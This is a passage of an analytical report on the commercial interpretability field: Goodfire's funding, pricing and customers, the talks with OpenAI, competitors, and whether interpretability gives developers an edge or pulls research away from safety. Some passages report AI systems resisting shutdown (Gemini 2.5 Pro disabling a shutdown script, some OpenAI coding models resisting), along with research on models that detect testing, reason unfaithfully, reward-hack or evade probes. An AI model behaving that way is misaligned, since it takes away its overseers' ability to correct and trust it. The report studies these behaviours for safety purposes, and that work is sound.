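Hobbhahn and Chan published several replies. Nanda wanted a large, open field and thought that researchers should worry more about choosing good projects than about whether to publish them. Nanda also thought that trying to predict every indirect effect on capabilities would paralyse people. Stephen Casper, another AI safety researcher, noted that many techniques for making models interpretable make them less capable, and thought that people should often avoid research that is too risky to publish. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have preferred a community that shared its work only internally and promised not to use it to improve capabilities.

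Nanda's position seems right for most dictionaries. A dictionary for a model that anyone can already download does little to help a rival developer build a better one, and it lets outsiders test safety claims. The argument for caution is stronger for methods that change how a model learns, because an efficient method for removing unwanted behaviors could also make training cheaper or the model more capable.

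Goodfire draws the line in roughly the same place, but profit alone would be enough reason to do so, so an outsider can't tell which reason decided a particular case. Hobbhahn and Chan's proposal would help because Goodfire could show an unpublished method to a few independent researchers without giving it to competitors.

### Whether commercial funding has closed the field

So far, companies have made interpretability tools more available than they would otherwise have been. Universities could not easily have paid for Gemma Scope, let alone its successor. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their dictionaries for Claude and GPT-4 private mainly because the models are private, and they were already doing so in 2024, before Goodfire released its first paid product.

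Academics depend on these companies continuing to release tools and feature dictionaries for free. Google's team had already made research on such tools a lower priority when it released Gemma Scope 2. As researchers move to newer models, someone will have to pay for new dictionaries, unless the models' own neurons prove good enough to use instead.

Commercial funding has made research on training less open. Training a model against a probe can make the probe less reliable, so auditors particularly need to check Goodfire's claim that models don't learn to evade its unpublished methods. They can't check this until Goodfire shares the methods.

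## How interpretability companies earn and raise money

Goodfire keeps some of its training methods secret partly because it hopes to sell them. It has not published revenue figures, so outsiders cannot tell how well its sales are going. More is known about its prices, contract terms and funding, which allow a rough estimate of how many customers it would need.

### Ways of charging

Goodfire first charged by the token for access to Ember, its interface for steering models. Contrary Research reported in August 2025 that Ember's token count was nearly tripling every month and that hundreds of researchers were using it. Goodfire had withdrawn Ember by February 2026, so this growth was a poor guide to lasting demand.

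Goodfire now sells seats for Silico, software it launched in April 2026. Silico includes an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on a customer's model. The product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, lists no price and invites companies that train or fine-tune models to request access. The Cognitive Revolution reports a price of $1,000 per seat per month for businesses, and says that Goodfire plans special prices and grants for safety researchers.

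Goodfire also sells research contracts, in which its engineers work on the customer's model. These can easily cost $1 million or more. The same amount would buy 83 Silico seats for a year, but the customer's own staff would have to decide what to investigate and whether to believe the results.

Companies can also charge for monitoring by volume, such as per thousand messages. The price then can't be much higher than the cost of the cheapest alternative that works. For Rakuten's filter, a seller could make a good profit if the only alternative were a large LLM judge, but a small fine-tuned classifier matched the probe and costs so little to run that it leaves almost no profit.

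Owners can also sell the whole company, as the founders of several older explanation vendors did. A buyer may mainly want the staff or technology, so a high price doesn't necessarily mean high revenue.

### What a Silico customer signs

Goodfire's *Silico Terms of Use* leave the fees to a separate order form for each customer, with extra charges for usage above an agreed allotment. Customers own their models, their data and the record of their work on the platform, including prompts, experiments and results, but they give Goodfire a permanent licence to use this record to train and sell its own products. Goodfire may not identify the customer or reveal its confidential information in doing so. Besides fees, Goodfire therefore gets data about which experiments work, which should be valuable to a company building a research agent. A leading AI developer would probably refuse to grant this licence.

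Goodfire owns the probes it supplies with its platform, and customers must delete or return them when the contract ends. A company that built a safety filter on one of these probes could lose the filter when it stopped paying. Ownership is less clear for a probe that a customer trains on the platform, since customers own their results. The order form is a good place to settle who owns a custom probe.

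Goodfire does not guarantee that Silico's results are accurate, and it limits its liability to the fees from the previous twelve months. If Silico missed a serious fault in a model, a customer with ten seats could recover at most $120,000, and nothing for lost profits. Terms like these are common in business software, but they mean that a customer can't use a Silico subscription to shift the risk of a bad model to someone else.

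### Goodfire's funding

Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in June 2024. Ho and Balsam had worked together at RippleMatch, a recruitment company Ho had started, and McGrath had co-founded DeepMind's interpretability team. According to Contrary Research, Ho argued in a December 2023 LessWrong post that for-profit safety organisations could grow much faster than nonprofits and would bring in money that nonprofits couldn't get.

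| Date | Raised | Valuation | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $7 million | – | Lightspeed Venture Partners |
| April 2025 | $50 million | $200 million | Menlo Ventures |
| February 2026 | $150 million | $1.25 billion | B Capital |

These rounds add up to $207 million. Bloomberg's Rebecca Torrence gives a total of $209 million in *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B*.

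Anthropic invested in Goodfire's April 2025 round. According to Contrary Research, this was Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this kind of interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable. Anthropic has a large interpretability team, so its investment is better evidence that it believes in the field than that it needs Goodfire's products. Goodfire did not name Anthropic as an investor in its February 2026 round, but its list was incomplete.

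Goodfire's valuation rose about sixfold in ten months, while the company moved away from its first paid product. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, which announced the February round, cites the hallucination experiment, the Alzheimer's finding and several partnerships, but gives no figures for revenue or customers. Investors may have seen unpublished figures, but the public case for the valuation rested on research results and on what Goodfire might sell later.

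### What a public benefit corporation has to do

Goodfire has described itself as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, since its 2024 seed announcement. *AI Needs Interpretability*, a 2026 page by its investor Salesforce Ventures, still describes it that way. In Delaware, where most venture-backed start-ups are registered, the directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. They must also report to shareholders on that purpose at least every two years.

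The duty is weak in practice. Directors have wide discretion over how to strike the balance, and only shareholders can sue to enforce it, usually only if they together hold at least 2% of the shares. The status protects directors who turn down a profitable but harmful project, but it doesn't require them to put safety first. The purpose in Goodfire's charter also matters more than the mission on its website, which the company can rewrite at any time. In March 2025, the website described designing "superintelligent AI" and a safe transition to a world with such systems. By May 2026, the company's mission was to build "the next generation of safe and powerful AI".

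### The talks with OpenAI

OpenAI became interested in Goodfire after OpenAI's own AI caused security breaches in the summer of 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times while their staff were trying to understand the breaches. The two companies discussed either an acquisition or a partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher.

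OpenAI did not buy Goodfire. The assessment agreement of November gives it some of the same expertise without the purchase.

The price under discussion was at least four times Goodfire's February valuation and more than five times what Dynatrace agreed to pay for the monitoring company Arize. OpenAI would be unlikely to pay that much for Goodfire's sales. Altman's interest in one researcher suggests that OpenAI wanted the people and their methods. Cammarata's main claim about neurons is already public, so OpenAI could test it without buying anything, but it could not get a team that knows how to apply such ideas to a very large model from an essay.

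A $5 billion sale to OpenAI would have been very profitable for Goodfire's early investors. If the valuations include the money raised, the investors who put in $50 million in April 2025 bought a quarter of the company, and the next round reduced their share to 22%. That share would have been worth $1.1 billion in the sale, and Anthropic would have received part of it from its main rival. But Goodfire would no longer have been an independent assessor of OpenAI's models, and other developers might have stopped sharing their models with it.

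The talks are strong evidence that a leading developer thinks it needs interpretability, at least after a serious failure. They are weaker evidence of a market for Goodfire's software, because a developer that can consider spending $5 billion on a research team can also hire its own researchers.

### How many customers Goodfire would need

Goodfire's spending isn't public either, so suppose that it spends $50 million a year on research, salaries and computing before it serves any customers. This would use up the February funding in three years. If $S$ is this spending, $p$ the yearly price of a seat or contract, and $c$ the cost of serving it, Goodfire breaks even with

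$$n = \frac{S}{p - c}$$

seats or contracts. If serving customers were free, it would need about 4,170 seats or 50 contracts at $1 million each. The table uses more realistic costs. It assumes that 30% of the seat price goes on computing and support, and that each contract occupies two engineers for a year at $300,000 each.

| Product | Price per year | Assumed cost | Number needed |
|---|---|---|---|
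| Silico seat | $12,000 | $3,600 | about 5,950 |
| Research contract | $1 million | $600,000 | 125 |
| Larger contract, same staff | $3 million | $600,000 | about 21 |

At ten seats per customer, Goodfire would need about 600 customers for Silico. Most firms that use AI don't train models, so they have little use for Silico. Enough firms fine-tune models that 600 customers is plausible, but only if those firms find Silico clearly better than ordinary tests and a general-purpose coding agent.

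At $1 million per contract, Goodfire would need 250 engineers with rare skills, and its income would grow only as fast as it could hire. This is a good reason to put the engineers' methods into software. Contracts at $3 million look far better, but few customers have a problem worth that much, and those that do, such as the leading AI developers, often already have interpretability teams. Contrary Research lists these in-house teams among the main risks to the business.

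Breaking even would not justify the valuation either. If investors eventually pay a generous 20 times yearly revenue, a valuation of $1.25 billion requires $62.5 million in yearly revenue, and $5 billion requires $250 million. Earning $250 million would take more than 20,000 Silico seats.

### Evidence of paying customers

The clearest known customer is Prima Mente, the start-up behind the Alzheimer's model. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) lists it as one of Goodfire's first customers but does not report how much it paid. Rakuten's filter is also in daily use, though how much Rakuten paid for it is unclear.

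Goodfire also names Arc Institute, Mayo Clinic and Microsoft as partners. A partner may pay full price, pay a reduced price, or contribute only data and staff time. In February 2026, Goodfire was looking for "a few select design partners" for custom models. Design partners usually help shape an unfinished product in return for early access or a discount, so even a long list of them would be weak evidence of what other firms will pay. Contrary Research says several leading developers used Ember in their internal evaluations, but doesn't name any.

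Goodfire appears to be preparing to sell to more companies. In May 2026 it announced that it had passed SOC 2 Type II, an outside audit of data security that large firms often require from their suppliers. In July, the job-listing site TrueUp listed 25 openings at Goodfire, including ten in sales, marketing and growth and four in software engineering. The sales openings suggest that Goodfire expects demand, which may not materialize.

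Market forecasts don't help much in estimating demand for interpretability products. Contrary Research cites an estimate that the market for explainable AI would reach about $10 billion in 2025 and $25 billion by 2030. That estimate covers all explainable AI products, and most buyers of these products have never needed a model's activations.

### Other companies

Goodfire's competitors are much smaller, and some have moved away from selling interpretability directly. Tilde, also founded in 2024, raised $8 million from Khosla Ventures. It released Sieve, a tool that used sparse autoencoders to control models, a week before Goodfire announced Ember. By August 2025, according to Contrary Research, Tilde had shifted to infrastructure that makes interpretability models cheaper to train, such as systems for handling activations. The likely buyers of this interpretability infrastructure are other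 researchers, who are few and often have access to free tools.

Martian sells a router, which sends each prompt to the language model that should answer it well at the lowest cost. The company presents the router as an application of research into how models work, and it has funded prizes for interpretability research. But customers buy the router to lower their bills, and a competitor could build one by recording how well each model answers different kinds of question, without studying the models' internals.

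Leap Labs began with tools for explaining image classifiers and moved into scientific discovery. Its software trains a model on a research group's data and then extracts patterns that scientists can test. Interpretability is still central to this product, which, like Goodfire's work on Alzheimer's, has to compete with ordinary statistics.

Guide Labs depends on interpretability more than any of these companies, but it is too early to tell whether people will pay for its invitation-only platform, Clarity. Resect AI raised $25 million in September 2026, so investors were still willing to back companies besides Goodfire. Two smaller firms have chosen narrower markets. Reticular works on protein models, and Wisent offers guardrails that a customer can set up from a small dataset in minutes. Wisent had raised no more than £500,000 by August 2025.

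Transluce is a nonprofit that began with automated descriptions of neurons and now also builds software for examining the transcripts of AI agents. It accepts no payment from OpenAI for its assessment, which removes one reason to be lenient. However, it relies on donors to pay its researchers and can take on more audits only if they give more.

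## Judging whether understanding gives a developer an edge

People who invest in interpretability are partly betting that a developer that understands its models will do better than one that doesn't. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the best-known version of this claim in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*.

### What Amodei claimed

Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to create "a unique advantage", especially in industries that put a high value on explaining decisions. He was announcing a plan rather than reporting a success. He was also trying to get his rivals to do more safety research. He had just encouraged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to spend more on interpretability, and he told competitors who didn't want Anthropic to gain an advantage to do the same, though the advantage would no longer be unique if they did.

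Amodei's examples are high-stakes finance and safety-critical work, where he thinks companies hold back from using AI because nobody can set firm limits on its mistakes. He also mentions mortgage decisions, which the law requires lenders to be able to explain. This example is weaker than it looks because a lender could let Claude read the documents but leave the decision to a traditional scorecard, which already supplies the required reasons. If Claude made the decision, Anthropic would have to produce the explanations itself and convince a regulator that they were accurate.

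Anthropic did not start this research to make money. A few weeks before the essay, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei cited the research's lack of commercial value in its first four years as evidence of the company's commitment to safety. He added that some value was now starting to appear "in the distance", according to the transcript in The Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic*.

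In its later statements, Anthropic doesn't claim to have gained this advantage. When the company raised money in May 2026, it listed safety and interpretability research among the uses, alongside computing and products (*Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*, 2026). In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic gives its purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, picks out ten main points from the filing, and interpretability isn't one of them. In Mowshowitz's reading, the core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

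OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made more modest claims. OpenAI presents its agreement with Goodfire and the three other assessors as an independent check on alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Google DeepMind justifies its Gemini probes mostly on cost.

### Four kinds of edge

"Advantage" could mean at least four things here, and each needs different evidence.

| Possible edge | Evidence that would show it |
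|---|---|
| Lower running cost | The same quality of service for less than the best method that ignores the model's internals |
| Faster repair | Less time to fix the same faults, with teams chosen at random to work with or without the tools |
| Better training or design | Two models trained with equal data and computing, only one of which uses an interpretability finding |
| Customers' trust | Customers who pay more or switch because of the explanations, rather than price or quality |

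A method can pass any of these tests and still give a developer no edge, because rivals may copy it. The clearest example is probes, which make monitoring much cheaper to run. Google and Anthropic both use them and have published how theirs work. A developer that ignored probes would be at a disadvantage, but neither company has gained much on the other.

On repairs, Amodei describes an experiment in which one team deliberately gave a model a fault and other teams tried to find it. He says some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability tools. According to Anthropic's report, three of the four teams found the fault. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model. The result shows that access helps, but not how much of the benefit came from interpretability and how much came from reading the data, which worked very well in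 Anthropic's later auditing game.

The repair of the Claude model that answered in Russian is better evidence that the tools are useful in ordinary work, but nobody has published how long the repair would have taken without them. Such repairs could easily pay for themselves. Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year in May 2026, so a fault that drove away 1% of its business for a week would cost about $9 million. Avoiding a few such faults would cover the salaries of a sizeable research team, but outsiders would probably never notice the difference in the company's results.

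The evidence on customers' trust is thinner. VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook* suggests that interpretable models could save businesses money on debugging, auditing and managing risk. It describes Anthropic as a lab that develops interpretable AI, which is an overstatement. Anthropic's researchers study Claude with interpretability tools, but Claude is no easier for a customer to inspect than any other closed model. VentureBeat also points out that Amazon and Google have invested billions in Anthropic while building their own models, and concludes that Anthropic's advantage may still be "budding".

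Sayash Kapoor, an AI safety researcher quoted in VentureBeat, calls interpretability "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour and sees it as one tool among many. A bank could reasonably agree, since it mainly wants few errors and someone to hold responsible for them. Businesses buy Claude, but they may do so because it writes good code. Anthropic could test whether trust matters to them by offering some customers an explanation with each decision and seeing whether they renewed more often or accepted a higher price, but no such test is public.

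In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says that the effort behind the long risk reports Anthropic publishes with each model could have gone into "pursuing maximal commercial advantage" (quoted in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*). The reports may still win over some cautious customers, but he didn't defend them on those grounds.

### A design based on how transformers copy text

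The best-documented case of interpretability influencing a model's design began in 2021 and 2022, when Anthropic researchers described induction heads, attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Ada Lovelace" appears in a text and "Ada" appears again later, an induction head finds the word that followed the first "Ada" and makes the model more likely to predict it next.

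Transformers, the design behind most language models, do this by comparing each token with every earlier one. Doubling the length of a text therefore roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. State-space models avoid this growth by updating a fixed-size memory at each token, but at the time they predicted text less well.

Fu, Dao and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, tried to find out why in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022). They tested state-space models on two small artificial tasks, one of which was based on induction heads, and found that the models were bad at recalling earlier tokens and comparing them. They then designed a layer, H3, that could do both. Leaving out some detail, it computes

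$$y = Q \odot S_{long}\bigl(S_{shift}(K) \odot V\bigr),$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are three lists of numbers computed from each token and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. $S_{shift}$ passes on values from the token just before, and $S_{long}$ is a memory that lasts for the whole text. At "Lovelace", the shift supplies $K$ for "Ada", and multiplying it by $V$ for "Lovelace" stores the two words as a pair. When "Ada" appears again, its $Q$ picks out that pair and retrieves "Lovelace".

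H3 matched attention on the artificial tasks. On ordinary web text, it came within 0.4 points of a transformer's perplexity, a measure of prediction error. A small model that combined H3 with two attention layers beat the transformer by 1 point.

The success was only partial. In *Zoology* (2023), Simran Arora and colleagues found that attention still predicted text better than later designs of this family, by up to 2.1 points. Poor recall of earlier tokens explained 82% of the gap. On a recall test, an attention model with 70 million weights beat one of the newer designs with 1.4 billion. Researchers had used interpretability to correctly identify an important ability, but knowing about it wasn't enough to reproduce it efficiently.

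H3 did lead to successful later designs. Researchers developed it into Hyena in 2023, and a later version of Hyena, combined with attention, became the basis of the DNA model Evo 2. Mamba, another 2023 design, uses part of H3's structure, and the chip company Nvidia now combines Mamba layers with attention in some of its language models. Lawrence Chan's remark that no advance from interpretability had lasted as models grew therefore looks a little too pessimistic.

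Interpretability's share of the credit is less clear. The other artificial task, which tests whether a model can look up a stored pair, dates from research in 2016, years before anyone described induction heads. The H3 team might have found the same weakness with that task alone. The Anthropic finding gave the team a good test and a clear goal, while the mathematics of the new layer came from research on state-space models.

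This case is also evidence against a competitive edge. Anthropic paid for the finding and published it, a university team used it, and Nvidia and the Arc Institute were among those who benefited.

### Claims of better models since then

A second line of work began when Xiao and colleagues noticed, in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), that many attention heads in transformers put most of their weight on the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are. The weights in a head must sum to 1, so a head must put its weight somewhere even when no token is useful. Models failed when software deleted the oldest tokens to save memory. Keeping the first four tokens solved the problem and let models process millions of tokens in a stream.

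In 2025 Alibaba's Qwen researchers reported that adding a gate to attention, which lets each head reduce its own output, largely removed this habit and also made models more accurate. They adopted the gate in one of their released designs. This is among the better recent examples of a developer linking a capability gain to what happens inside a model. However, the researchers found the gate by training and comparing about 30 variants, and studying the internals mainly helped them explain why it worked.

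Goodfire's hallucination experiment is a more direct attempt to improve a model with interpretability, but it used a mid-sized open model, and most of the gain depended on keeping the probes running. The Qwen team's uses of features are practical, but they don't show that features helped Qwen's models overtake a competitor.

No leading developer is known to have credited interpretability with a large capability gain in a model it sells. This is only moderate evidence that no such gain exists, because a developer with a valuable training method would have good reason to keep it secret. But companies like to advertise their research, and Anthropic in particular would have been glad to announce that Amodei's plan had worked.

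*Methodological disaster zone*, part of an annotated rap about the field on a Stanford website, repeats the common criticism that advanced interpretability methods often do no better than simple data analysis. If so, a developer could get most of the benefit by reading its training data carefully. According to the same page, post-training researchers have also had embarrassing results and carried on. A few bad comparisons are therefore reason to doubt particular tools, such as feature steering, rather than the idea of learning from a model's internals.

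### Why comparing developers settles little

If understanding gave developers a large edge in capability, Anthropic should be pulling ahead, since it made interpretability central to its work from the start. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, shows little sign of this. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so this lead was equal to about four months of progress. Less than a week later, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched it.

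This makes a very large advantage unlikely, but a smaller one could easily be hidden. Suppose a developer's score depends on its computing power $C$, its data and staff $D$, and its use of interpretability $I$:

$$\text{score} = a + bC + cD + eI.$$

Estimating the edge, $e$, would require data on many developers with known values of computing power ($C$), data ($D$) and interpretability ($I$), but there are only a few leading developers and they keep most of these figures secret. Anthropic might have had less computing power than OpenAI and made up the difference through interpretability, or it might have gained nothing from interpretability and had better data. Rich companies can also afford both more computing power and larger interpretability teams, so even a clear correlation would be weak evidence that interpretability helps.

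Publishing findings makes the comparison even harder. If every developer uses a finding that Anthropic published, all their scores rise and the gaps between them stay the same. Interpretability could then be valuable to the industry without giving any developer an edge.

The index also covers only capability. A developer that repairs faults faster or monitors its models more cheaply could earn more at the same score. The best evidence would come from a company training two otherwise identical models and using interpretability on only one. This is affordable for small models but very expensive for the largest.

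### Altman's interest in Cammarata's work

OpenAI's talks with Goodfire, and Sam Altman's particular interest in Cammarata's work, suggest that at least one rival took the possibility of an edge seriously. The Information called that work controversial in its headline. OpenAI was trying to explain its security breaches at the time, so it more likely wanted faster diagnosis than more capable models.

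Cammarata's essay describes the opposite influence, in which better engineering made a model easier to understand. Early interpretability researchers studied the image model InceptionV1 closely, but they could understand almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, using standard improvements that engineers had invented after the original was built. These improvements were meant to help deep networks learn, not to make them interpretable, yet 99–100% of the neurons in that layer of the new version were easy to interpret.

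This weakens the case for an edge, because any developer with a modern design would get clean neurons without extra effort. However, Cammarata attributes messy neurons to an ordinary failure to learn, so a developer who found a messy layer in a new model might have found a part that could learn better. Cammarata reports similar results in language models with up to trillions of weights, but has not yet shown that fixing such a layer makes a leading model more capable.

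Doubters question how much understanding neurons can help a developer, because inneratom-ai found that larger models use far more of them for each word. There is also no agreed way to measure how clear a neuron's meaning is. An automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 rated about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure, whereas Cammarata's figure for a newer model is about 90%. Better tools and different models may explain most of the change, but Cammarata is also wary of applying one standard threshold to every neuron. Without a standard threshold, a buyer would find it hard to check the 90% figure before paying billions for the team behind it.

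### If understanding speeds up AI

A real edge would have a downside for safety. Amodei describes "a race between interpretability and model intelligence", in which researchers need reliable ways to examine models before those models become extremely powerful. In 2025 he expected such tools within 5 to 10 years but thought extremely powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. If interpretability also makes models more capable, its commercial success speeds up progress in model intelligence as well as in interpretability.

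Suppose that, at the present pace, safety researchers need $T_s$ years to develop good enough tools, and developers need $T_c$ years to build a model that is dangerous without them. Commercial money makes the safety work $a$ times faster and capability progress $b$ times faster. The tools arrive in time if

$$\frac{T_s}{a} < \frac{T_c}{b}.$$

With $T_s = 5$ and $T_c = 3$, the tools would arrive two years late without the money. If the money doubles the pace of the safety work, they take 2.5 years. If it also speeds up capabilities by 10%, the dangerous model takes about 2.7 years, and the tools arrive just in time. If it speeds up capabilities by 30%, the model takes 2.3 years and the tools are late again, because any speedup above 20% brings the model in under 2.5 years.

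These numbers are invented, but they show that commercial work can be worthwhile despite the double effect if it speeds up safety work much more than it shortens the time available. The public record suggests that interpretability has had only a small effect on capabilities, which is disappointing for investors and mildly reassuring for safety. The balance would get worse if most of the money went into methods that improve training but do little to reveal hidden goals.

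A developer with a real lead could use some of it to wait. Amodei proposes something similar for countries. He argues that export controls on chips could give democracies a lead of a year or two, and that they could "spend" part of it on making interpretability work. A company could do the same with a lead it gained from interpretability. According to Mowshowitz, though, Anthropic's filing makes clear that the company will limit the pace of its most advanced AI only as part of an industry-wide effort. Without such an effort, Anthropic would probably use any lead from interpretability to build its next model sooner.

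## Judging whether commercial money moves research away from safety

Commercial money can help safety only if some of it pays for safety-critical work. Customers may reward researchers for finding known, frequent faults in today's models, while safety-critical work deals with rare faults that future models may conceal. Research on concealed faults could then shrink without anyone deciding to neglect it.

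A reasonable customer might have this effect. Suppose a company's chatbot holds a million conversations a year. A visible fault appears in 1% of them and costs the company a dollar each time, so removing it is worth $10,000 a year. A hidden fault appears once in a billion conversations but would do $1 billion of damage, an expected $1 million a year. If the company is worth $10 million, it can't lose more than that, so removing the hidden fault is also worth only about $10,000 a year to it. The company can check within days that the visible fault is gone, but it might wait a thousand years for the hidden one to appear. It would probably pay to repair the visible fault, although the hidden one does a hundred times as much expected damage.

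### What a shift would look like

If customers were drawing research away from safety, safety-critical topics should make up a falling share of publications, researchers who join companies should change subject, and companies should drop safety projects in favour of products. A falling share is not enough on its own, because a company can add product work without cutting its safety research. Budgets would be better evidence, but neither Goodfire nor Google DeepMind publishes its interpretability spending by project.

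According to Contrary Research, Eric Ho argued in 2023, before he co-founded Goodfire, that start-ups working on short-term safety concerns would position themselves to tackle long-term risks.

### Goodfire's publications

Goodfire lists 36 research publications from September 2024 to 11 June 2026. The table sorts 35 of them into three groups, leaving out one that only summarises another. A publication is safety-critical if it concerns something that a model conceals or does too rarely for ordinary tests to catch. It is product or science work if it does a job for customers or scientists, or corrects faults that users can see. The rest are classed as general understanding.

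| Aim | 2024 (from September) | 2025 | 2026 (to 11 June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Product or science | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| General understanding | 0 | 11 | 7 |

The safety-critical share of publications rose from 1 in 16 in 2025 to 4 in 17 in 2026, whereas it should have fallen if commercial money were moving research away from safety. With so few publications, though, the rise could be due to chance. If the five safety-critical publications had fallen at random among the 33 from those two years, at least four would have landed in 2026 about 19% of the time.

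The share of publications on general understanding fell the most, from 69% to 41%. But Goodfire was also publishing faster, and its output of papers on general understanding rose from 11 in a year to seven in just over five months, which is a higher rate. By this count, product work grew alongside basic research rather than replacing it.

Some of the classifications are debatable. Goodfire's two 2026 publications on tracing unwanted behaviour to training data count here as product work, but they could also help find concealed faults. Counting them as safety-critical would raise that category's 2026 total to six. The count also gives a short post the same weight as a year-long project, so it is a poor guide to where staff spent their time.

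Santiago Aranguri wrote or co-wrote at least four of the five safety-critical publications. Three of the five concern models that recognise when they are being tested or write reasoning that doesn't reflect how they reached an answer. Aranguri had earlier studied how to find unexpected differences between versions of a model as part of a training programme for safety researchers. In a June 2026 post that Goodfire shared, Aranguri wrote that Anthropic had cited the team's work in its published assessment of the Claude Fable and Mythos models. So a venture-funded company has produced safety research that a leading developer found relevant, but this part of its output could shrink a lot if one person left.

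Goodfire's best-known work since June has been on reward hacking and on neurons, neither of which is an obvious product. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) compares the neuron work with the field's original purpose, which included anticipating safety problems in future models. testingthewaters praises the research but regrets that outsiders can't tell whether the techniques work on developers' closed models.

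### Staff, critics and abandoned projects

At least one researcher seems to have continued the same kind of research after moving to Goodfire. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists Lucius Bushnaq at Apollo Research in January 2025. Bushnaq has since led Goodfire's work on splitting a model's weights, rather than its activations, into parts that people can understand. This is basic research, far from anything a customer could buy, but one case can't show what happened to everyone who moved.

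The main public dispute about Goodfire's direction followed its February 2026 funding round. A critic on TheManxLoiner's LessWrong page argued that the investors must expect to profit from leading developers' training runs, since most of the money is there. McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, replied that training on internal signals was one of several directions and not crucial to the company's profits. He called the leading developers "terrible customers", partly because each would want exclusive rights, so any deal would have to be enormous.

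McGrath also promised that Goodfire would not work on self-improving superintelligence. But he would not rule out selling to the leading developers, because Goodfire might want to offer them monitoring tools or, after strict tests, a training method.

The critic expected a leading developer to start as a customer or partner and then buy the company. The Information reported that OpenAI later explored an acquisition, but no sale followed. OpenAI became interested because of its security breaches and Cammarata's basic research on neurons, which is hard to reconcile with a simple story of commercial money diverting research from safety.

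Speaking to The Cognitive Revolution, Dan Balsam denied rumours that Goodfire has hidden research agendas. Outsiders have only the company's word for this. Goodfire says it keeps some of its training methods private, but that is different from concealing what it works on.

Ember, a commercial product, is the clearest example of something Goodfire has abandoned. Goodfire is not known to have closed a safety project to make room for a product, though a company would have little reason to announce that.

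### Google DeepMind's turn to nearer goals

A team with no venture capital changed direction more sharply than Goodfire did. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and six colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. They now start from a problem that matters for the safety of AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, and measure progress on a proxy task, a smaller version of the problem that they can study in today's models. For example, to prepare for hidden goals in future models, researchers can train a model to have a hidden goal and ask colleagues who don't know the goal to find it.

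The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was an important reason. The team spent much of 2024 making them reconstruct activations more accurately from fewer features. The scores improved, but nobody knew what error was low enough or what a better score would let researchers do. The team learned more by trying to use the features, for instance in probes applied to text unlike the training data, where the results were mostly poor. It still considers sparse autoencoders good for discovering things nobody was looking for.

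The researchers also recommend trying the simplest method first, even if it ignores a model's internals. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a series of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted, so the explanation may not cover every model.

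Nanda and colleagues deny that they changed direction to prove themselves useful to Google. They say they have a lot of autonomy and that researchers outside AI companies had argued for the same approach. They also distinguish their proxy tasks from applied interpretability, which solves a problem users have now. But two of the eight authors, Engels and János Kramár, led the work on the Gemini probes, which can save Google money. Commercial pressure may have had some influence, but the disappointing results are enough to explain the change.

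Researchers' tastes matter too. Nanda and colleagues think their field does too much curiosity-driven work because many researchers find it more appealing. Dan Hendrycks, a longtime sceptic, welcomed the change in a comment and blamed the earlier enthusiasm on a "genius worship culture". On either account, researchers could have neglected useful safety work for years without any commercial pressure.

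Other commenters thought the change went too far. One argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, so asking researchers to justify each project by its expected impact discourages breakthroughs. Another replied that the great majority of progress comes from small improvements. The team recommends checking after about two weeks whether an idea is producing anything, and says its own members disagree about how much basic research to keep.

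*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a criticism closer to the worry about customers. Studying a model's internals takes many resources, but researchers then have to compare their work with methods that ignore the internals and need far fewer. Only the projects that beat those methods survive, and they may not be the ones that taught anybody the most. A strict baseline could therefore push researchers away from basic understanding, just as a paying customer could.

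### The defence of full understanding

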